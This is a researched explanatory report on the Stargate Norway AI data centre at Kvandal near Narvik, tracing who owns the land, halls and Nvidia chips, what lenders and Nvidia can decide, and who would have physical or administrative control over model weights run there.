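# Stargate Norway near Narvik: who owns it, who runs it and who would control model weights there

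## What is being built at Kvandal, and which separate roles does such a site involve?

Stargate Norway is the name that OpenAI, Nscale and Aker gave in July 2025 to a planned AI data centre at Kvandal, outside Narvik in northern Norway. Construction continues, and several of the roles announced then have changed hands. Nscale, a London company that builds data centres, now owns the whole project. Aker, a Norwegian investment company, gave up its half in March 2026 and holds shares in Nscale instead. Microsoft has contracted for computing capacity at the site. OpenAI was to be the first customer, but no signed contract between it and the project has become public. Nvidia supplies the chips, which Nscale probably owns. Nordscale, a company that Nscale set up with the energy group Nordkraft, is to run the buildings. The weights of a frontier AI model, the files a thief would want most, cannot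 be in use at Kvandal until the machines are running. Who would control them depends largely on contracts that the companies have not published.

The companies involved are in different businesses. Aker, an Oslo-listed company controlled by the businessman Kjell Inge Røkke, held 22.68% of Nscale in July 2026, according to a lobbying registration filed with the Clerk of the US House of Representatives (2026). Nscale builds and operates data centres, rents out the chips inside them and sells software for using those chips, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI data center builder Nscale reportedly seeking $3B IPO* (2026). OpenAI develops the models behind ChatGPT. Microsoft runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses, so it both uses computing power and resells it. Nvidia designs graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation in AI, and has invested in Nscale. Nordkraft,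 a Norwegian energy group, has provided services on the site since construction began in 2025, as reported in The Energy Mag's *Nscale, Nordkraft Form Venture to Run Narvik AI Data Center* (2026).

### The site and the 2025 plan

Kvandal lies by the village of Bjerkvik in Narvik municipality. Narvik is 220 km inside the Arctic Circle, according to Global Construction Review's *OpenAI, Nscale and Aker to build massive Stargate datacentre in Norway*. The site's attraction is its electricity. In their joint press release of 31 July 2025, Nscale (2025) and its partners cited plentiful hydropower, low local demand and limited transmission capacity. The limited transmission keeps power cheap locally because it is hard to send elsewhere. In *Microsoft Narvik Norway* (2026), the research group Epoch AI puts the cost at 4 to 5 cents a unit, against up to 10 in other parts of Europe.

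The partners planned 230 megawatts (MW) of capacity, had "ambitions" for another 290 MW, and set a target of 100,000 Nvidia GPUs by the end of 2026. Only about a tenth of the 230 MW had funding when the project was announced. Aker and Nscale had committed about $1 billion to a first phase of 20 MW, and later phases were to follow as customers signed contracts. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* also described the number of GPUs as a target, and the company's own role as an opportunity it welcomed.

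Data centres are usually compared by their electrical power in megawatts, although this does not measure computing capacity. *Dette burde vært sommerens store nyhet* (Viseth, 2026), a commentary in the Norwegian trade paper Digi.no, lists TikTok's data centre at Hamar at 150 MW and the first stage of Google's at Skien at 240 MW. Kvandal, at 230 MW, would draw a little under 1% of Norway's record peak demand of about 25,000 MW.

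### What stands there now

The clearest documents on construction come from Sentia, a listed building group whose subsidiary HENT is a contractor on the site. In November 2025, Sentia (2025) announced that HENT could start preparatory work for a 25 MW building, one of several planned on the northern part of the site. A month later, Sentia (2025) reported a full contract for the building and its infrastructure. On 2 September 2026, Sentia (2026) announced two more buildings with a combined 75 MW. HENT does the civil, structural and architectural work on these two, which leaves the cooling, electrical equipment and servers to others. HENT now has three buildings totalling 100 MW under contract, with completion expected during 2027.

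Those may not be the same three buildings that appear in satellite images. By Epoch AI's reading of the images, Building 1 began to rise in August 2025, three months before HENT's first agreement. Cooling equipment was being installed at Buildings 2 and 3 by May 2026, well before HENT signed for its second and third. HENT may have started some work before its final contracts, as it did with the first building, so the two sets could overlap. Nobody has published a plan that matches them, so HENT's 100 MW can't safely be treated as everything under construction or added to Epoch AI's figures.

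The two sources also differ on dates. In the latest images Epoch AI describes, from 5 July 2026, the cooling on Building 1 looked complete, but the group believed no building was operating. It projected that Buildings 1 and 2 would be fully operational by the end of the year, with 92 MW for the computers themselves and the computing power of 265,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips.

Most other evidence favours 2027. *Nscale vil bygge gigawatt-datasenter i Helgeland* (Valle, 2026) gives that year for the first data centre at Narvik. In April, Nscale (2026) promised Microsoft more than 30,000 of Nvidia's new Rubin GPUs there, also in 2027. The Swedish utility Vattenfall will supply much of the first phase's electricity from 2027 to 2031, according to *Vattenfall and Nscale Sign Long-Term Renewable Power Deal* (Ashish, 2026). Digi.no's *Ja til sjøvannskjøling av datasenter i Bjerkvik* reports that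 Narvik's politicians agreed to a study of a cooling plant that would pump in cold water from the fjord and return it warm, and which must be in place before production starts in 2027. Building 1 could perhaps run earlier on the cooling it already has, but the whole campus looks unlikely to be running by New Year.

News reports from November 2026 leave it unclear whether the first machines are on. *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt* (Seglsten, 2026) includes a photograph of the site, captioned as under construction. (The article is about a contract option in Texas that Microsoft dropped.) Eleven days later, *Nscale ввела в эксплуатацию два ЦОД и 25 тыс. ИИ-ускорителей* (ServerNews, 2026) reported that Nscale's amended share prospectus counted seven active sites, up from five at the end of August. The article does not name the two new sites, so Kvandal could be one of them.

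The same account almost rules out the original target of 100,000 AI chips at Kvandal by the end of December. Nscale had 50,000 active across all its sites in mid-November, so it would have to switch on twice that number at one unfinished campus in about six weeks.

Nscale still uses the 230 MW figure for the campus, and its borrowing suggests that it plans to reach that capacity in stages. In May Nscale (2026) announced $790 million in committed loans for the site, plus an option to borrow the same amount again for a further 115 MW, half of the total. The lenders have not committed to the second amount.

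### The layers of a data centre

*Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* (Fenstad, 2026) named OpenAI as the customer at Kvandal in September 2026. Two months later, a caption in Seglsten, in the same trade paper, described the site as a collaboration with Microsoft, among others. The confusion arises partly because roles have changed and partly because people speak of "the data centre" as if it had one owner and one user. An AI data centre has at least six layers, and a different party can hold each of them.

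The bottom layer of the site is the land and the grid connection. Aker worked on this layer before there was much of a data centre. In August 2025 its subsidiary Aker Narvik Holding and Nscale notified the Norwegian competition authority of their joint venture. Their *Simplified notification of a concentration* (2025) lists nine companies that held potential data centre sites in the north, Kvandal among them. Such land can be transferred separately from anything built on it. Bloomberg's *UK’s Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025) reports that Aker paid for part of an early stake in Nscale with the land for the data centre. The grid connection can be harder to get. Fenstad reports that Nscale is now in the queue at Statnett, the national grid operator, for capacity at several other Norwegian sites.

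The next role is owning the halls, the buildings that house the servers and their power and cooling equipment. The owner of the halls need not own any of the chips inside. Nscale's list of its sites, *AI INFRASTRUCTURE*, describes more than 4,600 GPUs that the company is placing on the Icelandic campus of another operator, Verne. It lists data centres run by partners under a separate heading, including two in Stavanger and Oslo.

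The servers and chips are the third layer and the most expensive equipment on a site like this. The names of two of the three companies in the 2025 notification, Aker Narvik DC and Aker Narvik GPU, suggest that the partners planned to keep the data centre and the chips at Kvandal in separate companies.

Cloud software runs on top of the hardware and divides the machines among users and jobs. Nscale sells managed versions of Kubernetes and Slurm, two widely used programs for this, and in July 2026 it bought the software company Anyscale for $1.65 billion, according to SiliconANGLE. A large customer may use its own software instead.

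The customer is another role, and may be a middleman. If Microsoft rents GPUs from Nscale, it may run its own models on them or resell the capacity to another AI company. If it resells the capacity, the company whose model is running would not be the one that signed the contract with Nscale. The model's weights are the top layer.

### Colocation, bare metal and GPU rental

A data centre company and its customer divide these layers according to what the customer is paying for. In the oldest arrangement, colocation, the customer puts its own servers in someone else's hall and pays for space, power and cooling. The customer's staff, or technicians acting for it, need access to the building to maintain the equipment.

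Aker Narvik Holding and Nscale contrasted this arrangement with newer ones. With infrastructure as a service, the customer rents servers, storage and networking over the internet and doesn't need to visit the site, because the provider maintains the equipment. GPU rental as a service applies the same idea to AI chips. The provider buys and installs the GPUs, and the customer pays a set price, based on time, to use them remotely. The two companies gave Nscale's older site at Glomfjord, also in northern Norway, as an example of a data centre that offers only GPU rental. They said the service is appealing because GPUs are expensive to buy and run, and a provider can spread the expense over several customers.

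Rented GPUs come in two main forms, virtualised servers and bare metal, and Nscale has advertised both in an entry for a 2025 trade event. A virtualised server is a share of a physical machine. The provider's software divides up the machine and keeps running underneath whatever the customer installs. A bare-metal customer gets the whole physical server and installs and runs the software on it, including the operating system.

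| Arrangement | Who owns the servers | Who runs the basic software on them | Who looks after the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colocation | Customer | Customer | Customer, inside the operator's hall |
| Bare metal | Provider | Customer | Provider |
| Virtualised GPU rental | Provider | Provider, with the customer's system on top | Provider |

Real contracts combine these roles. Nscale's application for a British trade mark, printed in the UK Intellectual Property Office's *Trade Mark Journal No.2026/009* (2026), lists colocation, hardware rental, server hosting, server administration and the rental of data centre facilities as separate services. A customer could in principle buy any one of them without the rest.

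Microsoft appears to be renting chips from Nscale at Kvandal. Epoch AI judges that Nscale probably owns the chips and Microsoft probably uses them, and Nscale has described the Microsoft deal as one for computing capacity, counted in GPUs. That would rule out plain colocation. The evidence doesn't show whether Microsoft gets bare metal or machines with Nscale's software underneath, which matters a good deal for who could read the data on them.

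### Model weights, and two kinds of control

Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, often hundreds of billions, until the model performs well. These numbers are the model weights. Producing them can take months on thousands of chips, but the finished weights are files that can be copied as easily as any other large file. Anyone who has a copy can run the model on other hardware without the developer's permission or the safeguards the developer has built around it, and the developer cannot recall the copy.

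To run a model, a company has to load the weights into the chips' memory. So if Microsoft or anyone else serves a frontier model from Kvandal, a working copy of its weights will be inside the halls. The owner of the halls won't necessarily have access to that copy, because control of the building and control of the weights can belong to different parties.

Physical control is the power to enter the data halls and touch, disconnect or remove equipment. A company with physical control can stop a model by cutting the electricity, or take a server away. If the customer has encrypted the disks and keeps the keys elsewhere, the stolen server holds only scrambled data. The weights are more exposed while a machine is running, because they are normally unencrypted in its memory and a skilled intruder with physical access may find a way to read them. Confidential computing, a set of hardware features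 that keep data encrypted even in use, is meant to prevent this.

Administrative control is the power to log in to the machines, configure and update them, and grant or withhold access and encryption keys. It does not require presence in Norway. An engineer in London or Seattle with the right credentials could copy a model's weights off a server at Kvandal over the network. A technician in Bjerkvik with physical access to the whole building might still be unable to read them.

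## Who owns the land and the halls?

Companies in Nscale's group have very probably held both the land and the halls at Kvandal since Aker gave up its half of the project in March 2026. Public documents cover the upper part of the ownership chain well but give less detail about the Norwegian companies at the bottom, including the one that should appear in the land register.

### Aker's land companies

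Aker was gathering data centre sites before it had a joint venture to put them in. In August 2025, Aker Narvik Holding owned 80% of Powered Land AS, according to the notification that Aker Narvik Holding and Nscale sent to the competition authority. Aker Narvik Holding held its nine site companies through Powered Land and another business, Aaktik Digital. The notification also lists nine places, so Aker seems to have kept each site in a separate company.

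Aker Narvik Holding belonged to Aker Horizons, a listed investor in green energy. Aker controlled Aker Horizons, and Kjell Inge Røkke controlled Aker through a holding company, TRG. Røkke therefore ultimately controlled the land, although Aker and Aker Horizons, both listed, had other shareholders too. Another shareholder held the remaining 20% of Powered Land. If the Kvandal company sat under Powered Land, Aker presumably had to reach an agreement with that shareholder before it could hand over the whole site.

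Keeping a site in its own company makes it easier to sell. Norway charges a duty of 2.5% of a property's value when a buyer registers as the new owner. Someone who buys the company that owns the land avoids the duty, because the registered owner stays the same. Commercial property in Norway is often sold this way, so the name in the land register may not show who controls a site.

### Three companies for one joint venture

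The notification concerned joint control of three companies: Aker Narvik DC DA, Aker Narvik GPU DA and Aker Narvik JV AS. The last two letters of each name show the company's legal form.

An AS (*aksjeselskap*) is a private limited company. Its shareholders can lose what they invested but don't ordinarily have to pay its debts. A DA (*selskap med delt ansvar*) is a partnership in which each partner is liable for the debts in proportion to its share. If a DA with two equal partners owed $100 million that it could not pay, its creditors could pursue each partner for $50 million. Large companies usually limit this risk by holding their share through a separate limited company.

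Tax is a common reason for accepting the extra liability. Norway taxes the partners in a DA rather than the DA itself, so a partner can deduct the project's losses from its other income. A data centre tends to make large paper losses in its early years because its expensive equipment loses value before much revenue comes in. This may be why Aker and Nscale chose a DA, though neither appears to have explained the choice publicly.

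Separate partnerships for the data centre and the GPUs would have let the partners finance or sell the halls without the chips, or the reverse. That would make sense because a hall can serve for decades, while a chip may be out of date within a few years. The purpose of Aker Narvik JV AS is less clear, but it could have been a holding company for the two partnerships or a separate company that managed them.

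The partners marked the notification as containing business secrets and proposed a public version without them. The published information does not show which of the three companies would take the land, what each would own, or which decisions would need the consent of both sides. The companies' names are good evidence of a plan in August 2025 but weaker evidence of who owns what now, because Nscale has had sole charge of the structure since March and could have merged or renamed any part of it.

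### What each partner put in

The partners committed a joint total of about $1 billion, including borrowing, to the first 20 MW phase. At least $250 million of it was reportedly to be equity, the owners' own money, which in an equal venture means at least $125 million from each. Some press reports doubled these sums, apparently because they mistook the joint total for each partner's contribution. *Stargate Norway gives Nscale credibility*, a short analysis by Sacra, which researches private companies, puts the total for the phase at about $1 billion.

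Most of that money was probably for chips. It works out at $50 million per megawatt, far more than a building and its cooling normally cost. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on Nscale’s US$790 Million Norway Data Center Financing* (2026) describes the 2026 loans, which are secured on the project, as supporting a 108 MW data centre. That is about $7 million of borrowing per megawatt. Even if the halls cost twice what Nscale borrowed, they would cost less than a third of the 2025 figure per megawatt.

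In September 2025 Aker also invested $285 million in Nscale's Series B, a round of fundraising from private investors (Aker 2025). It paid part of this in land, which according to Bloomberg was the data centre's own site. The site was to pass to Nscale in exchange for shares, and then to the joint venture, which Aker half owned. It is unclear how much of the $285 million was land.

The investor was a wholly owned subsidiary of Aker, whereas Aker Horizons had outside shareholders. The land, or the company holding it, had therefore probably been transferred within the Aker group before Nscale received it.

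The investment gave Aker 9.3% of Nscale. Aker (2025) told the Oslo stock exchange that it also gained the right to convert its half of the joint venture into more Nscale shares if Nscale went public. An earn-out, an additional payment that depends on later events, could have raised Aker's stake by 2.9 percentage points to 12.2%, according to FilingReader's *Aker invests $285m in Nscale's $1.1bn funding round, becomes major shareholder* (2025).

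### From half of the venture to a share of Nscale

The joint venture, Aker Nscale, formally began on 13 October 2025, when Aker (2025) announced that the partners had met all the conditions and closed the deal. The partners had equal ownership, but Aker's side had a strong influence on how the company was run. Its headquarters were at Fornebu, outside Oslo, where Aker has its own head office, and its chief executive was Kristian Røkke, Kjell Inge Røkke's son.

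Under the original terms, the two companies would have remained equal owners at least until Nscale's listing. On 9 March 2026, Aker (2026) announced that, as part of Nscale's Series C fundraising round, it would instead transfer its half of the venture to Nscale, invest another $350 million in cash, and receive the earn-out in full. The transfer replaced the conversion right. After the transfer, Nscale would own 100% of the joint venture company, "directly or through affiliates", and the joint venture agreement would end. Aker (2026) reported on 27 March that it had completed its part that day.

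The phrase about affiliates may reflect the rule that a DA needs at least two partners. Nscale could not hold either of the two partnerships through a single company, so it would have to bring in a second company from its group or change the legal form. Aker's announcement refers to one joint venture company, while the notification listed three. Either the partners simplified the plan before closing, or that one company owns the other two.

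Aker reports its percentage stake in Nscale in two ways. Its share of *issued capital* is based on the shares that exist today. Its *fully diluted* share is lower because the total also includes the shares Nscale would have to create if everyone with options or similar rights used them.

| When | What changed | Fully diluted | Issued capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Series B investment completed | 9.3% | – |
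| March 2026 | Cash, roll-up and earn-out completed | 23.9% | 27.3% |
| Expected after the purchase of American Intelligence & Power | Nscale pays partly in new shares | 22.7% | 25.8% |

In March, Nscale agreed to buy American Intelligence & Power Corporation, a US company. Aker said in a statement carried by FinancialReports that it expected the purchase to be "slightly ownership dilutive", since the sellers would receive shares as well as cash. The 22.68% stake in the July registration with the Clerk of the House of Representatives matches the expected fully diluted figure, so the dilution seems to have happened as planned. The same form names Aker DC Holdings AS as the Aker company that holds the stake.

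Most of the increase in Aker's stake in Nscale, from 9.3% to 23.9%, was payment for the joint venture. The Series C valued Nscale at about $14.6 billion, so $350 million in cash would buy about 2.4% of it. The earn-out accounts for up to 2.9 percentage points on the 2025 terms. That leaves at least nine points, worth about $1.3 billion at the same valuation, for Aker's half of Aker Nscale. This rough estimate is probably low because it ignores how the new round diluted Aker's older shares. The price can't have been for land and unfinished halls alone, since by October 2025 the venture also claimed a multi-billion-dollar contract with Microsoft.

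### What the largest shareholder can still decide

Aker gave up its direct interest in Kvandal in the roll-up, but the press has been slow to reflect the change. In September 2026 Fenstad described Nscale as "Aker-owned", and the article's photo caption listed Nscale, OpenAI and Aker as building the data centre together. Aker is Nscale's largest shareholder, but it owns less than a quarter of the company on a fully diluted basis.

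In competition law, joint control normally means that each parent company can block strategic decisions, such as the budget, the business plan and the choice of senior managers. With half of the joint venture, Aker could probably have stopped a sale of the halls or a contract with a customer it did not want. Aker lost that power when the joint venture agreement ended. Nscale's management can now make such decisions for Kvandal, subject to Nscale's board and lenders.

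Aker has some influence on Nscale's board through its chief executive, Øyvind Eriksen, who was vice chair at the time of the roll-up. A vice chair ordinarily leads meetings when the chair is absent and has one vote like any other director. Nscale's present parent company has eight directors, according to CorpSignals' *Nscale Limited*, a company profile from around May 2026. Under English law, each director must act in the interests of Nscale as a whole, even when they differ from those of the shareholder who proposed that director.

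Nick Clegg, Sheryl Sandberg and Susan Decker also joined the board on 25 February 2026, according to Companies House's *NSCALE GLOBAL HOLDINGS LIMITED*, the UK company register's entry for Nscale's former parent. Clegg was Britain's deputy prime minister and later an executive at Meta, where Sandberg was chief operating officer. Decker was president of Yahoo. None of them comes from Aker, so Eriksen would have to persuade most of the other directors to win a vote.

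Aker's shareholder votes matter most for changes to the company itself. English law requires 75% of the votes cast to alter a company's constitution, so anyone with more than 25% can block a change. Aker's expected 25.8% of issued capital would be just enough. However, the CorpSignals profile reports no shareholder above 25%, the level at which a British company normally has to disclose who controls it. The profile may be out of date, since it covers a company that was only five months old and had reorganised that month. Aker's stake may also have fallen to 25% or less.

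In practice, Aker probably has a veto either way. Even with 22.7% of the votes, it could block a change whenever fewer than about 91% of the votes were cast. Nvidia's shares carry no votes, which raises Aker's proportion of the votes. But Aker cannot appoint or remove directors by itself, because that takes more than half of the votes cast. Private companies sometimes give large investors additional vetoes by contract, and Aker could have negotiated some that are not public.

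None of this gives Aker physical or administrative control at Kvandal, because a shareholder has no right to enter its company's buildings or give orders to its engineers. Aker's informal influence may matter more than its formal rights. Kristian Røkke stayed on as an adviser on the Norwegian projects. Nscale also needs money from investors like Aker, having lost $1.02 billion in the first half of 2026 on revenue of $140.6 million. Eriksen continues to defend Nscale in public. Tech.eu's *Microsoft "minor contract" loss, says Nscale key investor* (2026) reports that he tried to reassure investors in November after the company lost a contract with Microsoft.

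### The chain from Kvandal to London

Nscale Limited, the company at the top of the ownership structure, is newer than the project. *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026) describes the structure using the registration statement, or S-1, that Nscale filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Nscale Limited was formed in December 2025 as DSNS Holdings Limited. In a reorganisation on 4 and 5 May 2026, it became the parent of Nscale Global Holdings Limited, which had formed the joint venture with Aker, and of Arkon Energy, the Australian company from which Nscale had split off. Investors now hold their shares in Nscale Limited.

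The links between Nscale Global Holdings and the site are less certain. The group has a Norwegian subsidiary, Nscale Norway AS, which owns 51% of Nordscale, the company that is to run the buildings. There is also a British company called Nscale Ventures Holdings Norway Limited, whose name suggests that it holds Norwegian assets. Either could be the immediate parent of the former joint venture companies. With what is public, the chain looks like this:

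1. Nscale Limited, in London, is the parent of the whole group.
2. Nscale Global Holdings Limited, also British, is its subsidiary and was Aker's partner in the joint venture.
3. One or more holding companies, British or Norwegian, probably come next.
4. The former joint venture company, and any partnerships under it, should own the halls.
5. A separate company may own the land at Kvandal.

The uncertainty about the lower half of the ownership chain has little effect on who is in charge, because Nscale owns every link. It matters more in a dispute, because a lender, contractor or Norwegian authority has to deal with the particular company that owns the asset or signed the contract.

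Several later documents are consistent with Nscale owning the halls. When Nscale presented Nordscale, it said the new company would manage "Nscale's AI data center at Kvandal". Fenstad writes of HENT's work on Nscale's data centre, and Latham & Watkins name Nscale as their client in the loans for it. None of these proves title, but it would be odd for lenders to put $790 million into halls that belonged to someone outside the group.

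Nscale's shares do not yet trade on a stock exchange. Nscale (2026) announced its S-1 on 18 September, seven months after confidentially submitting a first draft. According to Rijo, Nscale plans to list in New York under the ticker NSCL and to become a public company, Nscale plc, before the sale closes. Each ordinary share would carry one vote. The September S-1 left the number of shares and the price blank.

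On 10 November, Reuters' *AI cloud firm Nscale considers delaying $35 billion listing, The Telegraph reports* (2026) relayed a newspaper story, which Reuters could not verify, that executives were considering delaying the listing until the next year. By 4 December, 东方财富网's *英国AI云服务商Nscale将IPO推迟至2027年 拟至少筹集300亿美元支持数据中心建设* (2026), an item on a Chinese financial news site, was reporting that Nscale had postponed the listing to 2027, most likely to March. It attributes the delay to unsteady investor confidence and construction obstacles at sites in Britain and Norway, but does not say which Norwegian site.

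If the original terms had still applied, the delay would have left Aker with half of Kvandal into 2027. Now that the roll-up is complete, a listing would change little at the site, because Nscale Limited, by then Nscale plc, would still be the parent of the companies that own the halls. The listing would dilute Aker again. If the new shares made up a tenth of the enlarged company, Aker's stake would fall from 22.7% to about 20.4%.

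### Who holds title to the land

Norway's mapping authority, Kartverket, keeps the land register (*grunnbok*), which lists the registered owner of each property. The registered owner at Kvandal is most likely either the site company that Aker once held or one of the former joint venture companies. Neither Aker nor Nscale seems to have announced which company took the title.

Nscale appears to be the ultimate owner, even without knowing that name. Aker used the land to pay for Nscale shares in 2025 and completed that purchase in October. If the land then went to the joint venture as planned, Nscale acquired the rest of the venture in the roll-up. If the land never reached the venture, it should have stayed with Nscale. Aker could still own it only if the parties never carried out the transfer to Nscale, even though Aker had already received its shares.

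Ownership is less certain at the edges of the site. Aker contributed only "a portion" of its Narvik land, and the partners hoped to add 290 MW to the first 230 MW. Nothing public shows whether the plots Nscale received include all the land needed for that expansion. Aker or a local landowner could still own some of it.

The halls and the land beneath them may also have different owners. Norwegian law allows a company to lease a plot and own the building on it, so one Nscale company could own the land and lease it to another. The register normally records long leases of this kind and any mortgages, so an extract for Kvandal should show who owns the land and whether the lenders have security over it.

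## Who owns the Nvidia chips, and what rights do lenders and Nvidia have?

A company in Nscale's group will probably own the chips at Kvandal and rent them to Microsoft, but Nscale does not seem to have named it. The company may not own most of the chips yet, because Nscale has promised them for 2027 and ownership normally passes around delivery. Four banks and a Norwegian state agency have agreed to make secured loans to the project, so they could force a change of owner if the borrower stopped paying. Nvidia has invested in Nscale but has no vote in the company and no evident right to give orders at the site.

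### From Nvidia to the data hall

Nvidia pays other companies, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, to manufacture its chips. A server builder then combines them with ordinary processors, networking and cooling in racks, the tall cabinets in a data hall. Nvidia's standard rack for its recent chips holds 72 GPUs, so 30,000 GPUs would fill a little over 400 racks.

Dell is the most likely builder of at least some of the racks at Kvandal. In September 2025 Nscale said it would use more of Dell's AI equipment in Europe. A month later, Nscale (2025) described its enlarged contract with Microsoft, which covered Norway and three other countries, as a collaboration with Dell. Nscale does not seem to have named a builder for the chips it added at Kvandal in 2026. Dell and its rival Lenovo also own stakes in Nscale, having invested alongside Nvidia in the Series C round that Nscale (2026) announced in March.

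Legal ownership, or title, passes from seller to buyer at the time set in their contract, often on shipment or delivery. An unpaid seller may keep a claim on the goods. Installing the racks or running software on them doesn't transfer title.

### Nscale, a subsidiary or the customer

Microsoft is the least likely owner, because a company doesn't normally rent equipment it owns. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Microsoft had signed a contract to rent infrastructure installed at the site. *AI数据中心公司Nscale公开递交美股IPO申请，英伟达持股超5%* (杨, 2026), an account of Nscale's S-1, describes the April 2026 deal as adding chips to Microsoft's existing lease there.

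Nscale also buys chips for its customers elsewhere. In February 2026, Nscale (2026) announced a $1.4 billion "delayed draw" loan, which the borrower takes in instalments as needed. The loan was to help Nscale buy GPUs for customers with signed contracts, with the chips as collateral. In August, Nscale (2026) closed two more loans of this type, totalling about $3 billion, mainly for GPUs and related equipment at sites in Texas and North Carolina. If Kvandal follows the same pattern, Nscale's group will buy the chips, borrow against them and repay the lenders from the rent.

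The February loan may be unrelated to Kvandal. Nscale said the loan would finance clusters in Norway, Portugal, Iceland and the UK, but did not name Narvik, and Nscale had other Norwegian sites. It also owned only half of the Kvandal project at the time. Unless Nscale or a lender links the loan to Kvandal, it is evidence of how Nscale usually buys chips but does not show who has a claim on the Kvandal chips.

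It is harder to say which Nscale company would hold title. One candidate is Aker Narvik GPU DA, the partnership that Aker and Nscale apparently planned for the chips. Lenders often prefer a separate company that owns only the chips and the right to the rent, because it has few other debts and they can take it over without disturbing the rest of the group. But Nscale could have abandoned the plan after it bought out Aker. It could also sell the chips to an outside finance company and lease them back, which would make the finance company the legal owner. Press coverage of the S-1 gives chip numbers for the whole group and doesn't identify the owner of the chips at Kvandal.

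### How many chips

Three chip counts for Kvandal are in circulation. Adding them together would give about 182,000, which is far too many.

| Announced | Number and type | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 100,000 Nvidia GPUs | Target for the campus by the end of 2026 |
| Autumn 2025 | About 52,000 GB300s | Microsoft's first contract |
| April 2026 | More than 30,000 Rubins | Microsoft's expanded contract, for 2027 |

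The GB300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and Rubin is the generation after it.

The July 2025 target of 100,000 chips was for the whole site, which works out to 2.3 kilowatts per chip over the planned 230 MW. Nscale planned nearly the same power per chip elsewhere that year, with 104,000 GB300s on a campus of about 240 MW in Texas and 23,000 in a 50 MW data centre at Loughton, near London. The target therefore looks like an estimate of how many chips of that generation would fill Kvandal. Microsoft's 52,000 chips were almost certainly part of the 100,000. At those ratios they would have needed between 113 and 120 MW, about half the campus, leaving the other half for OpenAI or someone else.

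It is less clear whether the Rubins add to the 52,000 GB300s or replace them. Nscale wrote in its April announcement that the campus "will add" the new chips and that the deal expanded the previous one. Taken literally, this would give Microsoft at least 82,000 chips.

The timetable suggests that the Rubins are replacing the GB300s. The campus was originally due for completion by the end of 2026. According to National Technology News' *Nscale raises $790m for AI datacentre buildout in Norway*, Nscale moved the date back to install Rubins, and a spokesperson called this a "deliberate decision made jointly with Microsoft". If the Rubins were an extra order for later halls, Nscale would have had no obvious reason to delay the GB300s.

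The halls now under construction also seem too small for both orders. HENT has contracts for 100 MW, and the committed bank loans support 108 MW. The GB300s alone would use all of that. Epoch AI projects that Buildings 1 and 2 will have 92 MW for computers and the computing power of 265,000 H100s, which fits the Rubins alone. By Nvidia's specifications, a Rubin is nearly nine times as fast as an H100 at the 8-bit arithmetic common in AI, so 30,000 Rubins would match the projection almost exactly. The match shows that Epoch AI expects the first halls to hold Rubins and little else, but it isn't independent evidence, because satellite images can't show which chips are in a building and Epoch AI probably started from Nscale's announcement.

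Even a replacement would expand Microsoft's computing power. A GB300 is worth about two and a half H100s on the same measure, so 30,000 Rubins would have roughly twice the computing power of 52,000 GB300s.

Nscale's totals for all its sites don't show whether Kvandal's GB300 order still stands. In August 2026 Nscale had nearly 289,000 chips active or under contract, of which 194,000 were Rubins, according to The Next Web's *Nscale wants a $51bn US IPO*. That leaves about 95,000 of other types, although Nscale had promised Microsoft around 200,000 GB300s ten months earlier, so it has apparently dropped or replaced more than 100,000 of them somewhere. The Texas order was big enough to account for the whole drop, and *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that some racks at an Nscale campus in Texas will hold Rubins. Without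 Texas, the GB300 orders from 2025, including Kvandal's, come to about 88,000, which could all be among the remaining 95,000.

The Rubins have probably replaced most or all of the GB300s in the first half of the campus. The second half has room for the GB300s, but the lenders haven't committed money to it, and by the time it opened, Microsoft would be getting chips a generation old. For now, "more than 30,000" is the safest figure for Microsoft's chips at Kvandal.

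### Nvidia as supplier, shareholder and lender

As a supplier, Nvidia has the most influence before it delivers the chips. It decides which customers get scarce new products first, and a late shipment could leave finished data halls empty. Nvidia has invested in Nscale, but Nscale warned in its amended S-1 of 12 November that Nvidia need not "give us priority allocation, favorable pricing or early access to new products" (reported in Dina, 2026, *Nscale's IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt*). After a sale, Nvidia has no more right to enter the halls or direct the work there than any other manufacturer. Nscale would still depend on it for repairs, technical support and the next generation of chips.

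Nvidia's shareholding gives it even less formal power. According to 杨, Nvidia received warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price) in the Series B round, which made it a holder of more than 5% of Nscale. After the listing, it would be the only holder of a special class of non-voting shares, Rijo reports. English law normally requires a company to get the consent of a class of shareholders before changing that class's rights, so Nvidia could block changes to the terms of its own shares. But it couldn't use those shares to choose directors or stop Nscale from signing a contract at Kvandal.

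Nvidia is also becoming one of Nscale's larger lenders. In September 2026, Nscale agreed to raise $3.1 billion, mostly or entirely through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. 杨 gives the split as $2.1 billion from investors and $1 billion from Nvidia. Nvidia's part could be notes or non-voting shares and was due to complete on 16 November. The amended S-1, however, put Nvidia's commitment at $2 billion. *AI cloud firm Nscale seeking $3.5B in pre-IPO financing* (Stanciuc, 2026) had reported the same figure from the negotiations. If the $3.1 billion total hasn't changed, Nvidia may also have been one of the investors providing the $2.1 billion.

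These notes are unsecured, so Nvidia can't seize a particular building or server if Nscale fails to repay. Nvidia would also rank behind the banks for anything at Kvandal, because the project's own creditors are paid first and only what remains goes to the parent company and its creditors. Investors who buy notes sometimes negotiate a right to block large asset sales or new borrowing. Nvidia may have done so, but no such term is publicly known.

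Nvidia has more informal influence than these rights suggest. Nscale depends on it for chips and, increasingly, for the money to buy them, so it will listen to Nvidia about which products to install and when. This influence is much weaker than the power to decide who may log in to a server in Norway. Nvidia may matter most to server access because it writes the firmware and drivers, the software that makes its chips work. This software runs on the machines after delivery, whoever owns them.

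### The loans for the Narvik site

In May 2026 Nscale named five lenders for the site: the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, the Nordic banks DNB, Nordea and SEB, and Eksfin, the Norwegian state's export finance agency. The Norwegian state is therefore a creditor of the project. Goldman Sachs designed the financing, but Nscale did not name it as a lender.

Latham & Watkins, the law firm that advised Nscale, divides the $790 million into a $725 million term loan, which the borrower repays on an agreed schedule, and a $65 million revolving facility, which it can draw, repay and draw again. The deal also includes an "accordion", an option to borrow another $790 million that the lenders have not committed to fund. That money is meant to fund a further 115 MW, which, added to the first 108 MW, would bring the campus to 223 MW, close to the planned 230 MW.

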